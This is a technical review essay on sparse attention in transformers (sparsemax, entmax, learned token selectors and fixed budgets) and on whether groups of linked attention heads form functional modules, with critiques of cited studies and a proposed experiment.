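Draye and colleagues made attention sparse with learned gates and a penalty on open ones, so an edge remains only if it improves predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. Other models have sparse attention because they replace softmax with a function that can produce exact zeros. Still others limit how many tokens each token can attend to, because full attention over a million tokens requires computing about half a trillion scores per head. What these patterns can reveal depends on what determines the number of edges.

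### Exact zeros without gates

Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, proposed a replacement for softmax called sparsemax. Among all lists of weights that are at least 0 and sum to 1, it picks the one closest to the list of scores, in ordinary straight-line distance. The result is

$$p_i = \max(z_i - \tau,\ 0),$$

where $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $\tau$ is the threshold that makes the weights sum to 1.

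If three tokens have scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1, softmax gives them weights of 0.45, 0.37 and 0.18. For sparsemax, if only the first two scores are above the threshold $\tau$, then $1.8 - 2\tau = 1$, so $\tau = 0.4$. The third score is below 0.4, as assumed, so the weights are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.

The zero depends on how far apart the scores are. If we halve all three, the weights become 0.52, 0.42 and 0.07. If we multiply them by five, the first token gets all the weight. Training sets the matrices that produce the scores, so it also determines how many edges each token has, and nothing penalises a model for keeping many. The zero also depends on which other tokens are present. Without the second token, the third would get a weight of 0.05.

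Peters, Niculae and Martins (2019), in *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, generalised this to a family of functions called entmax:

$$p_i = \max\big((\alpha - 1) z_i - \tau,\ 0\big)^{1/(\alpha - 1)}.$$

Setting $\alpha = 2$ gives sparsemax, and as $\alpha$ approaches 1 the function approaches softmax. Any $\alpha$ above 1 can produce zero weights, but doesn't always. With $\alpha = 1.5$, the three scores above give weights of 0.53, 0.39 and 0.08, and the last weight would reach zero only if its score fell to about −0.51. In *Adaptively Sparse Transformers* (2019), each head learns its own $\alpha$. On four translation datasets, models with these heads translated at least as well as models with softmax.

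A sparsemax zero is cleaner than a closed gate in SPARTAN, because a small change in the score of a token below the threshold leaves all the weights unchanged. But the zero applies only to one head in one layer, and the vectors of neighbouring words may still carry information about a word that gets zero weight there.

### Sparse weights on mixed vectors

In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) tested whether sparse attention points to a small set of influential words. They trained an LSTM (a kind of recurrent network) and a transformer with two layers of one head each on three text-classification datasets: long film reviews, short film reviews and newsgroup posts.

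Meister and colleagues first measured how many words influence each of the internal vectors that attention reads, using the entropy of the words' gradients. They scaled it so that 0 means a single word has all the influence and 1 means all words have equal influence. The entropy ranged from 0.46 to 0.93, so the vectors mixed many words under both softmax and sparsemax. Replacing softmax with sparsemax raised it from 0.71 to 0.72 for the LSTM on long reviews and lowered it in the other five cases. The largest drop was from 0.73 to 0.63, for the transformer on short reviews. Meister and colleagues suggest that sparse attention may encourage more mixing, but in most of these cases it came with slightly less.

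Next, they checked whether the prediction itself depends on fewer words when attention is sparser. They used a version of sparsemax with an adjustable parameter $\lambda$, where a larger $\lambda$ makes attention sparser. The simplest form divides the scores by $1 - \lambda$ before applying sparsemax. A $\lambda$ of 0.5 therefore doubles the scores, which changes the weights in the example from 0.6, 0.4 and 0 to 0.7, 0.3 and 0.

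Meister and colleagues report a negative correlation between $\lambda$ and the entropy of the words' influence for both models on all three datasets, ranging from −0.41 to −0.94. This would mean that entropy falls as attention gets sparser, so the prediction depends on fewer words, yet they conclude that entropy rises. Either the signs or the conclusion must be wrong, so this test can't support the claim that sparse attention spreads influence over more words. It isn't good evidence for the opposite claim either, since a strong correlation can come from a tiny change. It is safer to conclude that sparse attention never made the prediction depend on only a few words, because entropy stayed high at every level of sparsity.

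They also repeated Jain and Wallace's comparison of attention with gradients. On the long film reviews, the correlation between attention and the importance of the words fell as $\lambda$ rose. The picture across all three datasets is more mixed. These are the average Kendall's τ values when sparsemax replaces softmax:

| Model and dataset | Attention and words | Attention and internal vectors |
|---|---|---|
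| LSTM, long reviews | 0.36 → 0.31 | 0.77 → 0.98 |
| LSTM, newsgroup posts | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.78 → 0.98 |
| LSTM, short reviews | 0.25 → 0.45 | 0.80 → 0.97 |
| Transformer, long reviews | 0.67 → 0.44 | 0.76 → 0.92 |
| Transformer, newsgroup posts | 0.54 → 0.47 | 0.62 → 0.76 |
| Transformer, short reviews | 0.72 → 0.67 | 0.89 → 0.88 |

When they instead measured importance by deleting words, the correlation fell in three cases and rose in three. The evidence that sparsity makes attention a worse guide to which words matter therefore comes mainly from the transformer's gradients and from the long reviews.

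Sparse attention was a better guide to the internal vectors in nearly every case. For the LSTM, much of this follows from its design, because a vector with zero weight drops out of the only attention layer and so must also have zero gradient.

### Guessing a prediction from a few words

Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, reached a more favourable result with a different test. An explainer picks a few words from a text and passes them, without their order, to a simple second classifier that they call the layperson. The explanation succeeds if the layperson guesses what the original classifier predicted. These are the success rates when the explainer picks a fixed number of words:

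| Task and number of words | Largest gradients | Largest softmax weights | Largest sparsemax weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews, 5 | 79.4% | 84.2% | 85.2% |
| Long film reviews, 10 | 86.3% | 93.1% | 93.3% |
| News topics, 10 | 96.5% | 97.6% | 95.9% |
| Yelp reviews, 10 | 70.5% | 81.0% | 82.5% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another, 4 | 76.7% | 78.7% | 82.9% |

Softmax attention beat gradients on every task, and sparsemax attention beat them on all but news topics. It is less certain that sparse attention beats ordinary attention, because the last column gives results for a different classifier, and Treviso and Martins say that success rates are comparable only for explanations of the same one. When people played the layperson on 200 long film reviews, seeing five words from each, they guessed correctly 89.3% of the time with softmax, 89.0% with sparsemax and 73.5% with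 gradients.

Sparse attention did have one practical benefit, since nobody had to choose how many words to pass on. On the long reviews, sparsemax gave a non-zero weight to 13 words on average, and passing on those words worked about as well as passing on the top ten.

These results don't contradict those of Meister and colleagues. As with Wiegreffe and Pinter's simple network, success shows that the chosen words carry information about the prediction, but not that the classifier used those words to make it. Treviso and Martins treat success as a measure of how plausible an explanation is.

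Some later tests of faithfulness also favour sparse attention. In *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025), a penalty on attention entropy made attention the most faithful of the three explanation methods tested. *Sparse Token Routing in Efficient Transformers* (2026) reports that, on 200 medical questions, removing the tokens that a sparse gate scored highest caused a drop of 0.328, compared with 0.294 for removing the tokens with the most attention in an ordinary BERT. But the gate and BERT are different models, so the gap may not be due to sparsity.

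### Small circuits can connect mixed vectors

The results of Meister and colleagues do not rule out those from studies of circuits in attention-sparse models. Meister and colleagues mainly examine which words a weight refers to, while circuit studies examine which heads and edges carry a behaviour from one internal vector to another. A circuit can have five edges even if the vector at the start of each one mixes information from 50 words. Consistent with this, Meister and colleagues found that sparse weights matched the importance of internal vectors better than that of words.

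The models also differ in how easily they can mix information from different words. An LSTM passes information along the text before attention begins, and no sparse attention function can prevent that. In the sparse GPT-2, every edge that could mix words adds to the penalty, so its vectors should mix fewer words than the original GPT-2's. Measuring Meister's entropy in both models would test this directly.

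### Windows and fixed budgets

The simplest way to reduce the computation attention needs is a sliding window, in which each token attends only to the most recent ones. In Google's Gemma 3, for example, five out of six layers have a window of 1,024 tokens, according to *The Sparse Frontier* (Nawrot, Li and colleagues, 2025). The designers set the number and positions of the edges in advance, so the sparsity pattern is the same for every text, and only the weights inside the window can reveal learned structure. A token can also influence another without an edge between them, because five such layers in a row can pass information from about 5,000 tokens back.

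Top-k selection uses content to choose which tokens to read, but not how many. *SSA* (Shen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called MoBA, which divides the text into blocks and averages the keys in each one. Each token then reads the $k$ blocks whose average key best matches its query. With 16 blocks of 16 tokens, it reads up to 256 tokens, regardless of how many are relevant.

The number of edges is therefore a setting, so it can't show how many tokens matter. With a budget of 2,048 tokens, the last token of a 2,000-token text attends to the whole text, while the last token of a 128,000-token text attends to 1.6% of it. Attention looks far sparser in the second text even if both predictions require the same amount of information. The choice of tokens could still be informative if the text is much longer than the budget.

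### DeepSeek's learned selector

The Chinese company DeepSeek trains a separate small network, the lightning indexer, to make this choice. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the indexer gives each earlier token $s$ a score for the current token $t$:

$$I_{t,s} = \sum_j w_{t,j}\, \max(0,\ q_{t,j} \cdot k_s).$$

The sum runs over a few small heads with their own queries $q$, keys $k$ and weights $w$. The main model then applies ordinary softmax attention to the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores. All its heads share these tokens, so the selection can't show how the heads divide up their work.

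DeepSeek trains the indexer to match the attention weights, added up across all the heads and rescaled to sum to 1. The error in predicting the next token trains the main model but not the indexer. The indexer therefore selects tokens that the heads were likely to attend to, including attention sinks, even if those tokens don't affect the output.

Adding up attention across heads also favours heads with concentrated attention. Suppose one of 100 heads puts all its weight on a token that the others ignore. That token gets 1% of the total attention, and at most 100 tokens can get that much, so a perfect indexer would always select it. A head that averages over 20,000 tokens would lose most of them. Gao's bracket counter is this kind of head, and it needed spread-out attention to count brackets.

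Other companies use coarser units. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that reads 16 blocks of 128 tokens, always including the block that contains the current token. Each block gets the score of its highest-scoring token, so one relevant token can bring in 127 irrelevant ones. Each group of heads chooses its own blocks, which makes differences between groups visible, but nearly every token can select the same early block, which acts as a sink.

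In newer designs, an edge may lead to a group of tokens instead of a single one. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) compresses several neighbouring tokens into one entry before selecting. According to *HyScale* (2026), each entry covers four tokens, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next does something similar. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) explains that in the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 21 layers select 512 entries each, while another 20 read a version of the text in which each entry stands for 128 tokens. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) uses sliding windows in the first two of its 40 layers and compressed selection in the rest.

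Some evidence suggests that the choice of tokens is informative. *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026) tests a learned selector on a text with one relevant line among many distractors. In the layer examined, the selector chose 58% of the relevant line for the tokens of the question, compared with an average of 22% across all lines. It clearly favored the relevant line, but most of the tokens it selected were irrelevant. In two examples from *LISA* (2026), most of the selected tokens were recent ones, and others were punctuation marks or sinks. A selected token is therefore evidence of relevance only if the selector picks it more often than other tokens in similar positions.

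A selector can also keep missing a relevant token. *HyScale* points out that once sparse training begins, gradients reach only the selected entries, and the selector learns only from those. If it leaves out a token that would have helped, that training step provides no signal to correct the omission. DeepSeek and MiniMax reduce this risk by first training the selector alongside full attention.

### How much a model can do without

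Nawrot and colleagues tested how much attention a model can lose without retraining. They applied six selection methods to Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, on texts of 16,000 to 128,000 tokens. The answer varied greatly by task:

| Kind of task | Example | Effect of dropping attention |
|---|---|---|
| One question with the answer in one place | A question about one document among many | Little loss of accuracy with 95% dropped |
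| Several questions about separate facts | 16 questions about chapters of a story | Substantial loss with 80 to 90% dropped |
| Much of the text matters, or the facts are scattered | Finding the most frequent words, or following a chain of variables | Loss with only 50 to 67% dropped, for some methods |

So a claim that a model needs only 5% of its attention is incomplete unless it specifies the task. The pattern makes sense if attention has to reach the information a task requires, which gives the optimistic view some support. But a model that answers correctly with 5% of its edges may not need all of them, and the other 95% may have contributed to its answer when they were available.

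Models could drop a larger share of tokens from longer texts for the same loss in performance. With 95% of tokens dropped, they lost about 33% of their performance at 16,000 tokens, 26% at 32,000 and 20% at 64,000. To hold the loss near 20%, they had to keep roughly 1,600, 2,100 and 3,200 tokens respectively. That number grew with the length of the text, but more slowly, so Nawrot and colleagues consider fixed budgets suboptimal.

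Some methods let the number of selected tokens vary, for example by selecting tokens until they cover 95% of the attention weight. FlexPrefill, the one that Nawrot and colleagues tested while models processed their input, did no better than a similar method with a fixed budget. They suspect this is because attention sinks can make up much of the required weight, so useful tokens with small weights are left out. Shen and colleagues mention a newer design, DashAttention, that uses entmax to select blocks, so the number of blocks can differ from one token to the next. That number could give some indication of how much context a token needs, though sinks could distort it too.

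Training can also change how many tokens a model needs to attend to. After DeepSeek trained its model with the selector on 944 billion tokens, the model performed about as well as its full-attention predecessor and scored four points higher on one independent test of long texts. MiniMax's 109-billion-parameter model also matched a version with full attention. These results show that a model can learn to work while attending to a limited number of tokens, but not that the tokens it leaves out were irrelevant to it before.

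### Why sparse training can spread attention out

Shen and colleagues found that a model trained with sparse attention doesn't concentrate on a few tokens when it can read all of them. In full attention, the softmax divides weight among all the tokens, so training can improve a prediction by lowering the scores of irrelevant ones. In sparse attention, the softmax leaves out the tokens that the model doesn't select. Those tokens take no weight from the relevant ones, so training does little to lower their scores.

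Suppose a relevant token has a score of 8 and all the others have a score of 0. If the model attends to 256 selected tokens, the relevant token gets 92% of the weight. If the model attends to 8,192 tokens instead, the relevant token gets only 27%, because the small weights on thousands of other tokens add up.

Shen and colleagues trained models with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of text, then trained them further on longer texts. They tested how often each model could find one fact hidden in a long text:

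| Attention in training | Tokens it can read in the test | 4,000 tokens of text | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | All | 100% | 100% | 99.2% | 93.2% |
| Full | 256 | 53% | 11.8% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Sparse (MoBA) | All | 99% | 73.2% | 5.4% | 1.2% |
| Sparse (MoBA) | 256 | 82% | 27.6% | 12.4% | 3% |
| Both (SSA) | All | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 70.6% |
| Both (SSA) | 256 | 89.2% | 34.8% | 7.8% | 3.2% |

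Access to all the tokens helped the MoBA model at the two shorter lengths and hurt it at the two longer ones, where more irrelevant tokens compete. This fits the explanation, although the accuracies at 32,000 tokens are too low to conclude much from.

Their own method, SSA, switches at random between full and sparse attention during training and pushes the output of each toward the other's. The resulting model had the most concentrated attention of those compared. It averaged 60.3% on four common-sense tests when it could read only 256 tokens, about the same as the ordinary model's 60.0% with full attention.

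All these models learned from the same data, and their architectures differed mainly in attention. They all had a gate that reduces attention sinks, so sinks probably don't explain much of the difference in concentration. The concentration of a model's attention therefore depends partly on which tokens could compete for it during training, not only on how many tokens the data makes relevant.

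## Do groups of linked attention heads form functional modules?

Attention edges connect tokens, so researchers looking for functional modules need a different graph, one whose nodes are heads or neurons. They divide this graph into groups, and in the better studies they then remove a group and measure what the network can no longer do.

### Three ways to draw the graph

A link between two attention heads can mean that the weights allow one to read what the other writes, that the two tend to be active on the same inputs, or that changing one changes the other. The same pair can be linked by one definition and not by another.

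An induction head depends on a previous-token head, and the weights link the two strongly because the induction head reads the directions that the previous-token head writes. Co-activation may not link them, because the previous-token head does the same work on every text, while the induction head has something to copy only when the text repeats itself. Co-activation would instead link the induction head to other heads that respond to repetition, including heads that never exchange information with it. A causal test should detect the dependence, unless a backup takes over when the previous-token head is switched off.

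All three graphs would be accurate, and an algorithm could divide each of them into different groups.

### Clusters in image classifiers

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, drew the graph from weights. Their nodes were neurons (or channels, in convolutional networks), and the strength of a link was the size of the weight between two of them, ignoring its sign. They used an algorithm that looks for the division into $k$ groups with the lowest normalised cut:

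$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)},$$

where $W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)$ is the total strength of the links that leave group $X_i$, and $\mathrm{vol}(X_i)$ adds up the link strengths of all its nodes. Two separate groups of four fully linked nodes have an n-cut of 0. If we add one link between them, each group has a volume of 13, of which 1 leaves the group, so the n-cut is 2/13, or about 0.15.

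Uneven weights can produce clusters by themselves. Filan and colleagues therefore shuffled the weights within each layer, usually 50 times, and compared the trained network with the shuffled ones. These are some of their results with 12 groups, where a lower n-cut means clearer clusters:

| Network and images | Trained | Shuffled, average | Networks with a lower n-cut than every shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
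| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, clothing | 8.11 | 9.13 | 5 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, handwritten digits | 10.27 | 10.07 | 0 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, clothing | 9.97 | 9.95 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |
| VGG-16, photographs (ImageNet) | 7.80 | 8.21 | 1 of 1 |
| ResNet-50, photographs (ImageNet) | 4.13 | 4.19 | 1 of 1 |

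The first five rows show networks trained with dropout and then pruned to remove 90% of their weights. Without dropout, the CIFAR-10 networks were much less clustered than shuffled versions of themselves (8.13 compared with 3.60), so the result depends heavily on the training method.

The clusters are also weak. In the digit networks in the first row, an average of 70% of a group's link strength goes to other groups (the n-cut divided by 12), compared with 77% after shuffling. When divided into two groups instead of 12, none of the 40 fully connected networks tested was significantly more clustered than its shuffled versions.

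Filan and colleagues also tested whether clusters reflect the structure of the task. They placed two digits side by side and asked networks for the last digit of their sum, so that processing each half separately would be useful. These networks beat their shuffled versions by 0.72, while networks shown two digits of the same class beat theirs by 0.11. With clothing, the difference between the two kinds of network was much smaller, 0.41 compared with 0.35.

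Another experiment makes me doubt that clusters say much about the data. 

Networks that memorised random labels for 3,000 images of random noise had an n-cut of 8.75, compared with 9.15 for shuffled versions of them. This gap was larger than for networks trained the same way, without dropout, on real digits (8.88 and 9.18), although the noise had no structure to learn. Networks that failed to memorise their random labels showed no gap. Clusters therefore seem to accompany any kind of learning, including memorisation.

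### What a graph score leaves out

The two common scores, modularity and the normalised cut, both work poorly at the extremes. If a network has only one job, the right division is a single group, and its modularity score $Q$ is exactly 0. If every head does a separate job, the right division has one head per group. No links then fall inside groups, so $Q$ is negative, which is worse than the 0 for putting all the heads in one group. The normalised cut gives a single group a perfect score of 0, so researchers have to choose the number of groups in advance.

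A graph score also doesn't measure what passes along a link. Groups joined by a strong link may be independent in practice because the link carries the same value for every input. The only signal that determines which of two functions a group performs may pass along a weak link.

Even the strength of a link can be arbitrary. In many networks, we can multiply all the weights into a neuron by ten and divide all the weights out of it by ten, which changes the graph without changing the network's outputs. When Filan and colleagues trained networks to be clusterable, they rescaled the weights to a standard size so that training couldn't make a network seem more clusterable through this kind of rescaling alone.

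### Five communities in GPT-2

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, applies the weight-based approach to attention heads. A head writes to the residual stream through a matrix $W$, and a later head reads from it through a matrix $R$. There are three versions of $R$, because a head reads separately for its queries, keys and values. The coupling coefficient is

$$C = \frac{\|RW\|}{\|R\|\,\|W\|},$$

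where $\|\cdot\|$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Dividing by the sizes of $R$ and $W$ means that rescaling either one has no effect.

$C^2$ is a weighted average of how well the directions the earlier head writes to match the directions the later head reads from. If the earlier head writes along a single direction, and the later head has 80% of its squared reading strength on that direction and 20% on a perpendicular one, $C^2$ is 0.8. If the two heads were oriented at random, the expected value of $C^2$ would be $1/d$, where $d$ is the width of the residual stream. For GPT-2 small, which has a width of 768, that is 0.0013.

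In an untrained GPT-2, only about 4% of head pairs were more than two standard deviations from chance. In the trained model, 55% of pairs were above that range for keys and 34% were below it, so in those pairs the later head reads directions the earlier one avoids. Nearly half of all pairs were coupled more than chance would predict, and linking all of those would have made the graph very dense. Wang therefore compared each pair with other pairs of the same kind, the same number of layers apart, and kept only the exceptional ones, which made up 1,051 of 28,512 possible connections.

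The resulting graph has 717 links among 133 of the 144 heads. The Louvain algorithm, which searches for the division with the highest $Q$, found five communities of 38, 30, 25, 21 and 19 heads, with a $Q$ of 0.283. Each community spans at least eight of the 12 layers.

That score is weak evidence of communities. Wang doesn't report a score for random graphs with the same number of links. The heads average 10.8 links each, and by the $1/\sqrt{c}$ rule a random graph that dense would score roughly 0.30.

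The stability of the communities is better evidence, because a random graph tends to have many different divisions with nearly equal scores. Louvain's result depends partly on chance, so Wang ran it with ten random seeds. Nine runs found five communities and one found six, with $Q$ between 0.264 and 0.285. Agreement with the original division averaged 0.84 on the adjusted Rand index, where 1 means identical groups and 0 means chance agreement. (*Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (2025) deals with the same problem by running Louvain 100 times and grouping components that usually end up together.)

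All five of the model's main induction heads were in the same community of 30 heads in every run. Random assignment to the five communities would put all five induction heads together about once in 440 tries. Two of the three name movers from the indirect-object circuit were also in that community.

### Removing the induction community

To find out what this community does, Wang gave GPT-2 a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy of it. The model can predict the second block only by copying, so the drop in prediction error from the first block to the second measures copying. Wang then fixed the output of selected heads at its average and measured how much of that drop disappeared:

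| Heads removed from GPT-2 small | Number | Copying lost | Copying lost with random heads from the same layers (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% |
| Main previous-token head | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| The other 24 heads | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% |
| Everything except the induction heads | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% |
| Whole community | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% |

The community contains most of the copying mechanism, and a search for individual induction heads would have missed much of it. Removing the previous-token head alone has almost no effect, which is consistent with single heads being replaceable. Removing it together with the other 24 heads reduces copying far more than the two removals do separately, which suggests that those 24 include its backups.

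The evidence that the community is a separate module is much weaker. Wang's only check on other abilities is the prediction error on ordinary text, which rose by 0.51 nats, meaning that the probability of the actual next token was typically about 40% lower. Some of this increase may come from worse copying, since ordinary text repeats names and phrases. But Wang does not report how much the random sets of heads raised this error. The two name movers are also a reason to expect that the community has other functions.

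The results for larger models are harder to interpret:

| Model | Heads in the community | Copying lost | Random heads, same layers | Random heads from outside the community |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 47 of 384 | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| Pythia-160M | 25 of 144 | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |
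| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 of 144 | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |

A loss above 100% means that the model predicted the copy worse than the original block. The result replicates well in GPT-2 medium. In GPT-2 large, removing the community raised the error on ordinary text by 4.8 nats, so it badly damaged the model in general. In Pythia-2.8B, the community contains 43% of all heads, which is very large for a module, and half of the heads in the same-layer control sets came from the community itself. GPT-Neo loses most of its copying ability whichever heads one removes, and Wang doesn't count it as evidence.

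Wang computed these links from the model's weights without running it on any text, so they show which heads could communicate but not whether they do. The communities of linked heads would be the same whether the heads' attention on a given text was sparse or diffuse, so finding them isn't evidence that sparse attention reveals modules.

### Heads that focus on the same texts

*Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) does use attention patterns to build its graph. For each of 2,000 texts, Xu recorded each head's largest attention weight on any token and whether it was above or below that head's usual level. Xu then linked heads whose attention tended to be sharply focused in the same texts, even if they focused on different words.

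Xu then grouped the heads, picked one promising group in each case and set its output to zero. These are the changes in prediction error, in nats:

| Model and text | Heads removed | Change in error | Change with random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, artificial repetition | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 |
| Pythia 1B, artificial repetition | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 |
| OLMo 1B, natural text | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 |
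| Pythia 1B, natural text | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 |
| OLMoE, natural text | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 |

Xu counts the first four groups as circuits, though the 25-head group only weakly. In the second-to-last row, the error barely changed, but accuracy fell from 27.9% to 21.1%. Removing the group from OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, improved its predictions, even though the grouping had matched known types of head better than groupings from random divisions of the texts did. Heads can therefore focus on the same texts without doing anything useful together.

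The four positive results have problems too. On the artificial repetition, OLMo was right only 1% of the time before Xu removed any heads, so this test can't show much about copying. On natural text, the groups came from the first few layers, while the random heads seem to have come from the whole model, and early heads may simply matter more. Xu also used labels for known types of head to choose among possible groupings, so the search wasn't fully blind. None of the tests measured whether the model kept its other abilities.

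Xu also followed some heads through training and found that a clear attention pattern and an effect on predictions can appear at different times. After 512 training steps, Pythia's previous-token heads already attended strongly to the previous token, but removing them didn't hurt predictions, perhaps because no later head was using their output yet. In OLMo, the heads that would eventually attend to the first token already affected predictions after 1,000 steps, when they did not yet attend especially to that token. Xu describes this as function appearing before the pattern, but those heads may have had a different function at the time.

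Other recent studies group components by activity without using attention weights. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) links neurons that are repeatedly among the most important for the same predictions, correcting for neurons that are important nearly everywhere. It then tests on new data whether each group is necessary and sufficient. In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) compare how the lengths of heads' outputs vary together while a model writes an answer. The heads that seemed to combine information were mostly in the middle layers, and removing them lowered reasoning accuracy more than removing random heads did. This is evidence that heads at different depths do different work, but not that heads within a layer form separate modules.

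### Starting from the job

Another approach is to choose a job first and look for the weights that do it. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, trained a network, froze its weights and learned which of them could be deleted while the network still did one part of its task. The surviving weights are the candidate module. Deleting those weights and keeping the rest tests whether the module is separate.

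In one experiment, a network received four numbers and had to add the first pair and the second pair, keeping the last two digits of each sum. Guessing would be right 1% of the time. These are the results for a feed-forward network:

| Weights kept | Accuracy on pair 1 | Accuracy on pair 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% |
| Those needed for pair 1 | 100% | 1% |
| All except those needed for pair 1 | 20% | 94% |

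The network has two nearly separate modules by the removal test, but both perform addition, so it has learned the same operation twice. Csordás and colleagues found that weight sharing between two tasks depended more on whether they used the same inputs and outputs than on whether they were the same operation. A clean division in a network can therefore reflect the layout of its inputs instead of the structure of the problem.

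They suggest that reusing one adder is hard because the network would have to route both pairs into it and both answers out. Attention makes some routing easier, and a head applies the same weights at every token. But a transformer they trained to translate commands such as "jump twice" into actions also failed to reuse its parts fully. When they kept only the weights needed for some combinations of commands, the transformer did badly on other combinations that followed the same rules.

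Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, made the conditions for modules as favourable as possible by generating data from a known set of rules and building networks with exactly one module per rule. In the attention version, each token has its own rule, which determines how it finds two other tokens, what it retrieves from them and how it combines the results. A perfectly specialised network would use a different module for each rule.

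Mittal and colleagues compared networks that had to learn this assignment with networks that were given the correct one, which did best. Those that had to learn it beat ordinary undivided networks by only a small margin, and often didn't specialise properly. In one example, a module was never used while another handled two rules. Perfect specialisation helped a lot only when there were many rules. In *On The Specialization of Neural Modules*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024) similarly conclude from theory that building a network out of modules doesn't guarantee that they specialise.

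These results weaken the inference that a network has learned modules because its training data has separate rules. Even when the network is built with a separate part for each rule, training may not assign each rule to its own part, and an ordinary transformer starts training without such parts.

### Comparing sparsity with modules in the same model

None of these studies measures both how sparse a model's attention is and how separate its functions are, and then compares the two. Xu comes closest, but groups heads by when they are focused and doesn't ask whether more focused heads belong to more separate groups. The sparse models of Draye and colleagues would be a good starting point for a direct test:

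1. Retrain copies of one model with penalties of different strengths on attention edges, using several random seeds for each strength. Keep the prediction error the same in all of them, and include copies retrained with no penalty.
2. Measure the sparsity of each copy's attention, leaving out sinks with negligible value vectors.
3. Group the heads by their causal effects on one another. Grouping them by attention edges would be circular, because deleting edges can raise $Q$ by itself.
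4. Remove each group and measure the damage to a wide range of tasks. Compare it with the damage from random groups of the same size in the same layers.
5. Check whether the damage is more confined to a few tasks in the copies with sparser attention.

If removing a group of linked attention heads harms only a few tasks, sparsity and modularity go together, at least in models trained for sparse attention. If the circuits get smaller but removing a group still harms many tasks, sparse attention has made the model easier to trace without dividing it into modules.

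Backup heads could distort the comparison. If the penalty removes them, taking out a group will do more damage to its main task in the sparse copies, and the group will look more specialised even if its functions haven't changed. Removing likely backups along with each group, in every copy, would reduce this problem. Including models with sparse weights but ordinary attention would also help. If their functions were just as separate, the number of attention edges would not explain the separation.
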